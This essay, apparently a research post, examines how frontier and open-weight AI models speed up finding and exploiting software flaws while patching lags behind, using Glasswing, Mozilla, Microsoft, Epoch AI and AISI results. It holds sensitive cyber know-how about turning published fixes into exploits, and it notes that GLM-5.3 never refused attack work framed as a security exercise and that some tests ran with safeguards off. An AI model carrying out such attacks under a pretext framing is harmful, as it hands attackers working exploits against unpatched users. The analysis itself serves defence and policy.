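Frontier models have improved a lot since GLM-5.3 came out. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), published on December 1, AISI reports that both OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network was hardened against attack and nobody had planted a way in, and both models had to do original security research to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, about twice the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt on the easier network in July.

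AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not simply have repeated the attack. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. In a real company, someone might notice the intrusion and cut it off. But $168 is so little that an attacker could try many companies and give up on those that respond.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. If open-weight models follow it with the same lag of four to eight months, anyone will be able to download a comparable model between March and July 2027. This is a rough projection. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its measurements whether open-weight models would repeat the larger jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 repeated them on single exploits within weeks of that warning, but no open-weight model has yet been shown to match even Mythos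 Preview on long attacks.

### What does staged access buy?

Staged access means giving a strong model to selected defenders before everyone else. Z.ai did this for two weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI have no fixed end date for their restrictions, but the defenders' head start ends once someone else releases a comparable model without restrictions. For Mythos Preview, the head start lasted a little under five months, from April 7 to the end of August. Defenders in Project Glasswing used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues.

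The invented model of attackers' and defenders' searches gives a sense of how much such a head start helps. It has 1,000 flaws, and p is again the share of defenders' finds that lead to an installed fix. Suppose a new AI model lets its users search eight times as much for the same money, and only defenders have it at first. Attackers then hold the following number of usable flaws:

| Situation | Attackers' k | Defenders' k | p = 1 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 |
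|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 1 | 1 | 44 | 45 | 46 |
| Only defenders have it | 1 | 8 | 22 | 25 | 35 |
| Attackers catch up | 8 | 8 | 148 | 166 | 239 |
| Attackers catch up, and these defenders never had access | 8 | 1 | 298 | 301 | 314 |
| Attackers catch up, but defenders have a still better model | 8 | 30 | 16 | 48 | 173 |

During the head start, the number of usable flaws falls by half if every flaw found leads to an installed fix, and by about a quarter if only half do. When attackers get the same model, the number rises to more than three times the original. The head start has lasting value mainly if defenders have a better model by then, as in the last row. Even in that case, if only half the flaws found lead to installed fixes, attackers hold 173 usable flaws, nearly four times the original number.

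If a program's defenders never got access to the new model, its attackers end up with about twice as many usable flaws as they would if the defenders had it too and fixed everything they found. Staged access doesn't cause the attackers' gain, since they would eventually get a strong model anyway, but it determines which defenders are ready when they do. The defenders a company selects are often large organizations that already had good security teams.

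Some defenders have turned to open-weight models for this reason. Axios reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach after American models declined to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. His company depends on open models, and a critic in the same article calls the claim overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, because an unrestricted model helps defenders who can act on what it finds and leaves the rest more exposed to attackers.

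An article in Lawfare objects more broadly that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own and companies' systems, because everyone will eventually have a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The measured lags support the claim that dangerous models can't be kept from bad actors. Restrictions on one company's model have lasted no longer than it took a competitor to catch up, and the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far.

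A temporary restriction can still help. If a software maker needs three months to find a batch of flaws and ship fixes, a five-month head start lets it finish before attackers have a comparable model. Without the head start, it would be exposed for those three months. A hospital that installs the update a year after the head start begins gains much less, because attackers will have had a comparable model for about seven months by then. The restriction can therefore protect people whose browsers update automatically while doing almost nothing for equipment that nobody patches.

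## Are flaws being fixed as fast as they are found?

Flaws in open-source software are not being fixed as fast as they are found. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of released fixes for 629. Mozilla, using the same Mythos Preview model, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April. Mozilla's staff were fixing their own code, while most of Anthropic's reports went to projects that had not asked for an audit and often have no paid staff.

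### Where Glasswing's findings wait

Most of Anthropic's candidate reports are still waiting for human review. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as valid by November, but only 1,862 of these had reached maintainers. Some of the other 4,100 or so are not worth sending, because "valid" is a generous standard. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report everything it and the firms have confirmed. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review, sometimes at their request, and some of these may be false.

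The reports then wait for the maintainers, who had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087, though a response can be just a reply. A mailing-list post quoting Anthropic preserves the totals from May, which show how the backlog has changed since then.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a released fix | 97 | 629 |
| Patch rate | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

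The patch rate doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a fix tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic's total grew by about 149 reports a week, while the number of known fixes grew by about 23 a week.

Anthropic could report flaws faster, but some maintainers have asked it to slow down because they need more time to design patches, according to Anthropic's May update. Slower reporting eases the maintainers' workload, but the flaws stay in the software either way. Slower reporting also wastes some of the work of finding flaws, because others may patch them first. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 18 flaws that someone had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them.

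### Is it too early to judge?

In May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75 (14%). In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that something about the data seemed "fishy".

A patch rate measured this early will be too low. Suppose someone sends the same number of reports every week for eight weeks, and maintainers release a fix exactly six weeks after each report. At the end of the eighth week, only the flaws reported in the first two weeks have been fixed. The patch rate is 25%, although every flaw will be fixed within another six weeks. If the number of reports grows each week, the rate is even lower, because a larger share of the reports are recent. By convention, researchers give software makers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and Anthropic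 was still early in that period.

The same problem affects Anthropic's statement that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average could include only flaws that already had a patch, so in May it left out all the slow cases.

By November, the 1,596 reports that maintainers had received by May 22 were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 known fixes were for those reports, and none for the thousands that followed, only 39% of the early reports would be patched. The true maximum is somewhat higher, because Anthropic has since found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them. But a lack of time alone can't explain the low patch rate unless a large share of those early reports were duplicates or many fixes have gone unnoticed.

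Maintainers also have good reason to leave some flaws for later. The May figures imply that they had patched 14% of the serious flaws but only about 2% of the rest (22 of 1,066). Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. A maintainer who trusts the reported severity will therefore treat many routine bugs as urgent.

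### Which count of fixes is right?

Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a seller of vulnerability data, checks Anthropic's totals against its public ledger. The ledger lists a coded fingerprint of each finding so outsiders can later verify what Anthropic knew and when. In late August, the ledger showed 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Garrity's count had reached only 217 by November, against Anthropic's 629. By his count, the patch rate is about 4%.

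Some of the gap may exist because many maintainers release fixes without publishing an advisory. Anthropic uses Claude to look for these fixes. Public records can badly undercount fixes. For example, Mozilla put 316 bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVE entries. Still, nobody outside Anthropic can yet check most of the 629.

Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger had more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), findings are withdrawn not only when they are wrong, but also when they duplicate a known issue or when someone edits their description and gives them a new entry.

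Even the higher count covers only released fixes, which many users may not have installed yet.

### How did Mozilla fix 423 bugs in a month?

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox in a typical month of 2025, and 60 to 70 in February and again in March 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) breaks down the 423 fixes that followed in April:

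| Source of the bug | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Mozilla's system with other AI models | about 37 |
| Other methods, such as fuzzing | about 37 |

Of the 271, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

The preparation had started in February, when Anthropic sent Mozilla its first batch of bugs from Opus 4.6. Mozilla already had machines and software for fuzzing the browser, and its engineers built a harness on top of them. The harness starts many temporary virtual machines, gives each one a file to search, and collects the findings in one place. The model has to write a test that reproduces each bug, so engineers never see findings that can't be reproduced. The engineers tuned the system with Opus 4.6 and could then swap in Mythos Preview.

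Mozilla connected the bug finding to its existing process for security bugs, which covers removing duplicates, tracking each bug, deciding its urgency and getting the fix into a release. More than 100 people contributed code, averaging about four fixes each. Others sorted the bugs, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla describes "a lot of work and long days", so it may not be able to keep up April's pace all year.

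Mozilla also saves time by not proving that a bug is exploitable. If AddressSanitizer reports a dangerous kind of memory error, Mozilla assumes that a determined attacker could use it and rates it as high severity. This removes most of C_I, the cost of assessing impact in the formula from Pesoli and colleagues, and leaves more time for repairs.

Some earlier work blocked attacks without any new repairs. Researchers had escaped the browser's sandbox by altering prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behavior. Mozilla then froze the prototypes in the browser's privileged process instead of fixing each escape separately. Mozilla's engineers saw in the harness's logs that the models tried this route many times and failed.

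The 271 is a count of fixes, so it doesn't give a patch rate. Mozilla has not said how many known bugs were still unfixed at the end of April, and it wrote in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

### Is money enough?

Microsoft fell behind even though it has far more engineers than Mozilla. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) uses internal documents to describe a "mad dash" at the company after Mythos Preview found hundreds of bugs in more than a dozen products, including Teams and SharePoint. Many of the bugs were critical. By late July, the model was still finding bugs faster than Microsoft could fix them. Dudley and Burke point to the company's reliance on decades-old code.

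Other large companies have also sped up their patching. According to Anthropic, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But a company that releases five times as many patches can still fall behind if its scans find ten times as many flaws, and several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

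Large applications pose a further problem because they contain many open-source components, which may themselves contain others. Each component needs its own patch and release, in sequence, according to an article for the Association for Computing Machinery summarized in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). One slow project can delay fixes for everyone who builds on it.

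### Can AI write the patches?

If models could repair flaws as cheaply as they find them, the backlog of unrepaired flaws would shrink as prices fell. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran an early test of this in August 2025, in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11.

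Those results suggested that writing patches was only a little harder than finding flaws. But no maintainer had to take responsibility for the 43 patches, and planted flaws may be easier to fix than old mistakes that other code depends on.

A 2026 study called FLAWED, from a research group at the password company 1Password, was less encouraging. About half of the AI-written patches failed. The name stands for "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects". Keith Hoodlet, who leads the group, says in an interview, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), that this describes the failure they kept seeing, a change that looks like a fix but isn't one.

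Hoodlet's team chose six vulnerabilities that defenders would want to repair quickly, with an average severity score above 9 out of 10. All six were less than about two months old when the work began in May. The team chose new ones to keep the models from repeating fixes they had seen in training, which Hoodlet thinks has inflated the success rates in earlier studies. But six is a small sample, and severe new flaws may be harder to repair than average, so the 50% figure could easily be quite different for another selection.

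A bad patch can pass an automatic check. In the FreeBSD flaw, a credential of up to 400 bytes went into a space with room for fewer than 100. If a model were given a crash caused by a 400-byte credential and wrote a patch that rejected anything over 300 bytes, the same input would no longer crash the program, though a 200-byte credential would still overflow the space. Someone who understands the function would see this at once, but a harness that only reruns the original input would report success.

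AI patches can be useful even when half of them fail. A maintainer who can reliably tell good patches from bad ones has to review two on average to get one that works, which saves time if reviewing a patch takes less than half as long as writing one. The danger is that she accepts a bad patch, closes the report and stops looking.

Companies already use AI to repair their own code on a large scale. Anthropic reports that business customers of its Claude Security tool used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to ownership, since a company fixing its own code doesn't have to go through private disclosure or wait for a volunteer. It is unknown how many of the 2,100 patches would have failed a test like Hoodlet's.

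Patches for other people's code have come more slowly. Google's CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs flaws, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, according to Zorz. The security firm Trail of Bits, whose system came second in DARPA's challenge, keeps a public tally of a bug-reporting effort whose reports often include a proposed fix. Of 2,036 potential bugs reported in 70 codebases, 466 have a fix that the project has accepted, and another 213 have one awaiting a decision. Maintainers have therefore yet to decide on almost a third of the fixes in those two groups.

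### Does it help to send fewer, better reports?

GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, and its owner, Microsoft, tried to do as much of the maintainers' work as they could. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

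According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft security model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed the duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then reproduced the remaining problems by hand and worked out a solution for each before anyone contacted the maintainers. They spent about two days on each project, or roughly one to seven hours per report, depending on how many of the seven worked at once.

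By November 15, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had appeared in an official release. The other 41 were waiting for the next one. Counting only released fixes, the patch rate was 14%, no better than Glasswing's early figure for serious flaws. The reports had moved the delay to the release stage, where it should be shorter.

An ImageMagick maintainer said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report, and that the checked reports were much more efficient. A Netty maintainer said finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended entirely on the maintainers' limited time. Both companies have an interest in a good result, and Microsoft announced a new version of its security model along with the pilot. All six projects receive money from a GitHub fund, so they may be better staffed than most.

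Microsoft used the same system on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) reports 59 bugs, 38 accepted fixes and 33 CVE entries. For eight of the flaws, the team demonstrated an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine, which probably helped get the maintainers' attention.

| Effort | Flaws reported | Fix accepted | Fix released | Counted on |
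|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing | 5,087 | not given | 629 (12%) | November 2 |
| Trail of Bits | 2,036 | 466 (23%) | not given | undated |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | 99 | 55 (56%) | 14 (14%) | November 15 |
| Microsoft on Linux | 59 | 38 (64%) | not given | November 11 |

The small, carefully checked batches have much higher rates of accepted fixes. The comparison is rough, because the reports differ in age and severity and the Linux kernel has many paid developers. But it fits what the maintainers say about their time. It also shows how much human work a high rate needs. At one to seven hours per report, a team of seven would need about two to sixteen years to prepare Anthropic's 31,600 unreviewed candidates in the same way.

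In the hypothetical model of attackers' and defenders' searches, cheaper search helped defenders in the end only if users installed fixes for more than 75% of the flaws defenders found. None of these open-source efforts has fixed that large a share so far, even before accounting for users who install fixes late or never. The shares will rise as the reports get older, and Firefox, which updates itself, may already be above 75%.

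### Why does the backlog grow?

If a project receives security reports at a rate of *a* per week and its maintainers can deal with *f* per week, the backlog changes by *a* − *f* each week. Cheaper auditing raises *a* but not *f*, and it may lower *f* if the maintainers spend their time on false reports.

Trouble starts before a reaches f. When reports arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, standard queueing theory gives the average time from a report's arrival to its completion as

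1 / (f − a) weeks

Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Some projects now receive hundreds at once. If the maintainers of such a project could handle four a week, 200 reports would take them 50 weeks.

| New reports per week | Capacity per week | Result |
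|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 | A report takes about 5 days on average |
| 3.8 | 4 | A report takes about 5 weeks on average |
| 5 | 4 | The backlog grows by one report a week, without end |
| 2.5, plus 200 at once | 4 | The extra reports take about 133 weeks to clear |
| 2.5, plus 200 at once | 8 | The extra reports take about 36 weeks to clear |

In the last two rows, doubling capacity cuts the time to clear the batch by almost three quarters, because ordinary reports use up more than half of the original capacity. This is the best argument for paying people to check reports and draft fixes, as GitHub and Microsoft did. Saving an hour per report helps most when a project is already near capacity.

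Maintainers can't always work at full capacity either. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, has a team that assigns CVE entries to their flaws. Following curl's example, it paused all security work from September 17 to October 6 to give its volunteers a rest (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*). No emergency came up. September was still the team's busiest month so far, with 34 CVEs published in a little over two weeks.

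Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* reports that 88,601 CVEs were published in 2026 by October 29, up 125% on the same date in 2025. This is partly good news, because a CVE entry often appears together with a fix, so maintainers and companies must be handling many more flaws than they did a year ago. But the rate at which models find flaws has increased more than the rate at which people fix them.

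Attackers can now search code cheaply, so they are more likely to find an old flaw while it waits in a maintainer's queue, though being in the queue does not itself make the flaw more dangerous. Finders who follow the 90-day convention will also publish a flaw's details at the deadline, even if no fix is ready.

### Will the backlog go away?

Anthropic calls the present an "interim period" in which people find vulnerabilities quickly and patch them slowly, and expects software to become much more secure afterwards. Mozilla's view that the number of flaws is limited implies the same, because each fix leaves fewer to find. Many of the bugs in Mozilla's April releases had been there for a very long time, one for 15 years and another for 20.

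New code can keep the queue full, however. Let S be the number of old flaws, n the number of flaws that new code adds each week, and f again the number that maintainers can fix. If f is greater than n, the time needed to clear the backlog is

S / (f − n) weeks

If there are 1,000 old flaws and developers fix ten flaws a week, clearing the backlog takes 125 weeks when new code adds two flaws a week, and 500 weeks, almost ten years, when it adds eight. If new code adds twelve a week, the backlog never clears, and in the long run the old flaws and the price of finding them hardly matter.

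Nobody seems to have a good measurement of n for these projects. Anthropic's candidate reports grew from about 23,000 in May to 38,000 in November, but this doesn't establish n, because Anthropic was scanning more code with newer models and does not separate old flaws from new ones. Firefox would be a better test. If its monthly number of fixes falls back toward 2025 levels while Mozilla keeps scanning with better models, the backlog there was temporary.

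AI coding tools could raise or lower n. They let people write much more code, and six authors summarized by Zorz warn that maintainers have to judge all of it before it enters a project. Because the same few people review new contributions and repair old flaws, a surge in contributions can raise n and lower f at once.

Cheap auditing can also lower n, if it happens early enough. In May, Mozilla was planning to scan each change to Firefox automatically as it goes into the code, and expected this to work at least as well as scanning whole files. A flaw caught then is much easier to repair, because the programmer still remembers the change and no user has the faulty version yet. It also needs no CVE entry, private disclosure or emergency release. But someone on the project has to read the warnings, and a volunteer who already has 200 unanswered reports may not want more.

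## Do published fixes help attackers before users are protected?

Yes, attackers can turn a published fix into an attack on users who don't have the fix yet. This used to take an expert days or weeks. In 2026, AI models did it within hours or days, first Mythos Preview and then the open-weight GLM-5.3.

### Why does a fix give the flaw away?

A fix for the FreeBSD flaw, for example, has to reject credentials that are too long for the available space. Anyone who sees the new check can infer that an overlong credential does some damage in the unpatched version. An attacker therefore doesn't have to search thousands of files and rule out false leads.

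The patch gap has two parts. Open-source projects usually fix the public code before they release the new version, and until the release users have nothing to install. After the release, only people who haven't installed it are exposed. Closed software such as Windows usually has only the second part, because outsiders first see the fix in the update itself.

Each published fix raises the risk to users until they install it. Suppose attackers have found 5% of a program's flaws on their own, as in the earlier model at the old price, and can exploit half of the flaws whose fixes they can read. Publishing a fix then raises the chance that they can use that flaw from 5% to 50%, and installing it lowers the chance to zero. A user who installs the fix after 19 days faces less total risk only if the flaw would otherwise have stayed open for more than 190 days. That is likely, since the zero-days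 in RAND's collection lasted 6.9 years on average. For a device that never gets the update, the chance stays at 50%.

Published fixes help attackers less when search is cheaper. If attackers can search eight times as much, they find about 33% of the flaws without help. A published fix then raises their chance by a factor of only 1.5, and the same user is better off with the fix published if the flaw would otherwise have stayed open for more than 29 days.

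### How fast can a frontier model use a fix?

Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) tested this by giving six Claude models 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. For each fix, a model received the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the program from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and none of Mozilla's private notes on the flaw.

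Mythos Preview crashed the unrepaired program for 14 of the 18 flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It built working exploits for 8, the first in just under an hour and all 8 in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, tested with its safeguards off, crashed the program for 11 flaws and built exploits for 2. Mozilla had taken a median of 19 days to release these fixes after adding them to its public code, so an attacker with Mythos Preview would have had plenty of time to use the exploits.

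The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The models attacked the JavaScript engine by itself, while exploits on a real computer would still have to get past Firefox's sandbox. The researchers had also picked out the security fixes in advance.

Xiao and colleagues then tested the models on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The models had only the compiled programs, which lack most of the names and structure that make source code readable. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws, for about $2,200 in total. It built exploits for 8 of them that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. These exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and no other model completed one.

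The longest of the eight took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines and forces a restart only on day 11. An 11-day delay used to be fairly safe. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

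Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of these and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. A company that uses the ratings to decide which patches can wait would have delayed the patch for that flaw.

An exploit is only part of an attack. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine, and attackers still have to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But Xiao and colleagues point out that building the exploit used to be the step that depended most on scarce experts.

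Later models have done this on a larger scale. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and built 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user higher privileges.

### Can a model that anyone can download do the same?

In October, Epoch AI tested whether an unsophisticated attacker could use GLM-5.3 to break into Firefox during the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the results.

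Mozilla describes security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements until they ship (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). GLM-5.3 therefore had to identify the security fixes itself. It received the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever was public on the day that version was released. The researchers told it once to look for fixes that users didn't have yet. It then chose the flaws and planned the attack without help.

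GLM-5.3 had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox tested, which covered September 17 to October 26. An attacker could use this access to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Model use cost about $1,000 per version. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

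The $1,000 is the cost of one more attack once the setup is done. The Firefox research cost more than $100,000 in total, including early trials and work on a realistic offline test environment, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. A criminal group could skip some of this work and reuse the rest for every new release, so its cost per version would fall with each release.

The published fixes were not always enough to build an attack. All the attacks on the most recent versions also used an unpublished flaw to get from limited control of the browser to the visitor's files. According to Cornelißen, GLM-5.3 rediscovered this flaw independently in every attempt, so the experiment tested the model's ability to find a zero-day as well as to read fixes. Epoch AI reported the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27, which should make similar attacks harder.

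Similar attempts on Chrome cost about $100,000 in model use, about a hundred times as much as one Firefox attack, and produced nothing an attacker could use. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They mention that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, might be better at this work.

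None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 stopped the work, and the model never refused. The researchers had called it a security exercise, but an attacker could make the same claim.

Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about how open-weight models affect the overall balance between offense and defense. Their experiment couldn't settle that question because it measured what attackers gain from published fixes before users are protected, not what Firefox's roughly 200 million users gain from the repairs.

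### Who installs late, and why?

Firefox is close to the best case because it downloads updates automatically. According to TechInformed, mid-sized companies take 56 days on average to remove known exposures. That figure is only a rough guide, because a few very slow companies can raise the average and an exposure may be something other than a missing patch. But even a tenth of that time is longer than Mythos Preview took to build any of its exploits.

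Companies have reasons to delay installing patches. Axios notes that IT teams often have to test a patch in case it crashes their systems, and that many fixes require downtime. Xiao and colleagues add that industrial control systems and medical devices may have fixed maintenance windows, guarantees of continuous operation, or software that only the vendor can change. Cornelißen reports that Ament and colleagues worry most about routers and phones, because updates for these often take weeks or months.

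*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes "trailing-edge organizations" that rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. It argues that many have escaped attack so far because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Neglecting security could even look sensible, since a year without an attack gave managers no reason to spend more. AI makes up for the shortage of skilled attackers. It also shortens the time between a disclosure and an exploit, so an organization that catches up with today's best practice may still patch too late.

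The paper cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Some of the other businesses probably have automatic updates and no written policy, so the share that updates within two weeks may be higher.

Money alone doesn't solve the problem, as the paper's account of the credit agency Equifax shows. In March 2017 the company was warned about a flaw in Apache Struts, a component of its web applications, and patched its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers broke in through that application two months later, stayed for 76 days and stole the records of about 148 million Americans. Equifax had not acted on an audit from years earlier that recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory of its systems. A cheaper AI audit of Struts would not have helped, because the fix already existed.

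The WannaCry attack of the same year also used a flaw that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier. It hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. In 2026, attackers have used new flaws within 10 to 20 hours of disclosure, according to Digital Today.

Other users can install every update on the day it appears and still be exposed to a flaw that anyone can look up. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca, describes projects that repaired a flaw in their development code but never copied the repair into the current release, a step called "backporting". He says that the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability and often named the security advisory in the change. Someone has to remember which versions still need the repair, and small projects tend to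 neglect the tools that could do this automatically.

Nisimi's scans have, by his own count, found thousands of these gaps, though not every missing fix will matter to users of the release. The same mistake can happen in Linux distributions, which keep older versions of many programs in use and copy fixes into them.

Devices that no longer get updates are the extreme case. The earlier model of both sides' searches ignored what attackers learn from published fixes. If they can exploit every flaw that either side finds, a device that never installs a fix has this many usable flaws out of 1,000:

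| How many times cheaper search has become | Attackers' own finds | With published fixes added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 139 |
| 8 | 330 | 699 |
| 30 | 777 | 989 |

At the old price, defenders' work nearly triples the number of flaws that attackers can use against this device. Replacing the device or taking it off the network becomes more urgent as defenders find and fix more flaws.

### Do faster releases close the gap?

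Chrome's patch gap was once 35 days. *Google is switching to weekly Chrome updates to boost security* (BetaNews) reports that updates every two weeks cut it to 15 days, and that weekly updates from 2023 brought fixes to users another 3.5 days sooner on average. *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google began piloting two security releases a week this summer. In May, Mozilla moved Firefox from one planned small update between major releases to weekly updates, according to *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (Meehan, 2026). Since September, Mozilla has also released a major version every two weeks instead of every four.

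If programmers finish fixes at random times and each one ships in the next release, the average wait is half the time between releases. The table also gives the share of fixes that are public for more than 48 hours before they ship, because that was the time limit in Epoch AI's experiment.

| Time between releases | Average wait | Public for more than 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 14 days | 93% |
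| 2 weeks | 7 days | 86% |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 71% |
| Half a week | 1.75 days | 43% |

In practice, users wait longer for fixes, because new versions need testing and not every fix goes into the next small update. Firefox was already releasing weekly updates when GLM-5.3 broke into all six versions. Even with two releases a week, many fixes would be public long enough for attackers to use them before users are protected.

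Attackers may have more unshipped fixes to choose from than they did before AI sped up the search for bugs, even though each fix now reaches users sooner. The number of fixes that are public but not yet shipped equals the number published per day times the average wait in days. Help Net Security reports that Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. That is over eleven times as many per version, while moving from one release a week to two only halves the wait. Most of these bugs probably can't support an attack on their own, but GLM-5.3 needed only a few useful ones.

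Frequent releases also put more strain on user support. Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) says support questions rise by about 30% in the first ten days after a typical release. With a new version every two weeks, those ten days take up most of the cycle. Mozilla also expects more pressure on the volunteers who translate its help pages and warns of burnout. The regular schedule does replace some unplanned work, since Firefox 152 alone needed up to six extra updates.

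### Can a fix stay private until it ships?

Mozilla and Google already hide the details of security bugs until most users have the update (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*; Google, 2026, Chrome 152 release notes). But GLM-5.3 recognized Mozilla's fixes from the code, without those details. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the code change itself private until it is ready to ship, and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws.

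Several serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, show how long users can wait for a fix. Willison (2026) quotes the timeline of Wiz, the security firm that found the first of them with AI models. Wiz reported the flaws on August 24, PHP acknowledged them four weeks later, and the fix and the details were due to come out together on October 21. This would keep the first part of the patch gap close to zero, but every PHP user had to wait 58 days for a fix, and attackers could have found the flaws with similar models in that time.

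Secrecy also conflicts with how open-source projects work, because they rely on outsiders to review and test changes. Working privately leaves more work for the few people who are allowed to know. Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, wrote in April in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that his team's private process was "bursting at the seams". He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found with AI, which would make an embargo (an agreed period of secrecy) pointless. Tarreau (2026), a Linux kernel developer, replied in the same discussion that he increasingly treated such flaws as already public.

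Stanley later summed up the objection that AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that others could find a flaw with the same model amounts to saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. That objection has become weaker since April, because the top models now cost over 60% less. But it still has some support. In the Windows test by Kim and colleagues, only 16 of 70 zero-days were found by more than one model, so an embargo can still keep many flaws secret. Stanley continued to advise his colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary.

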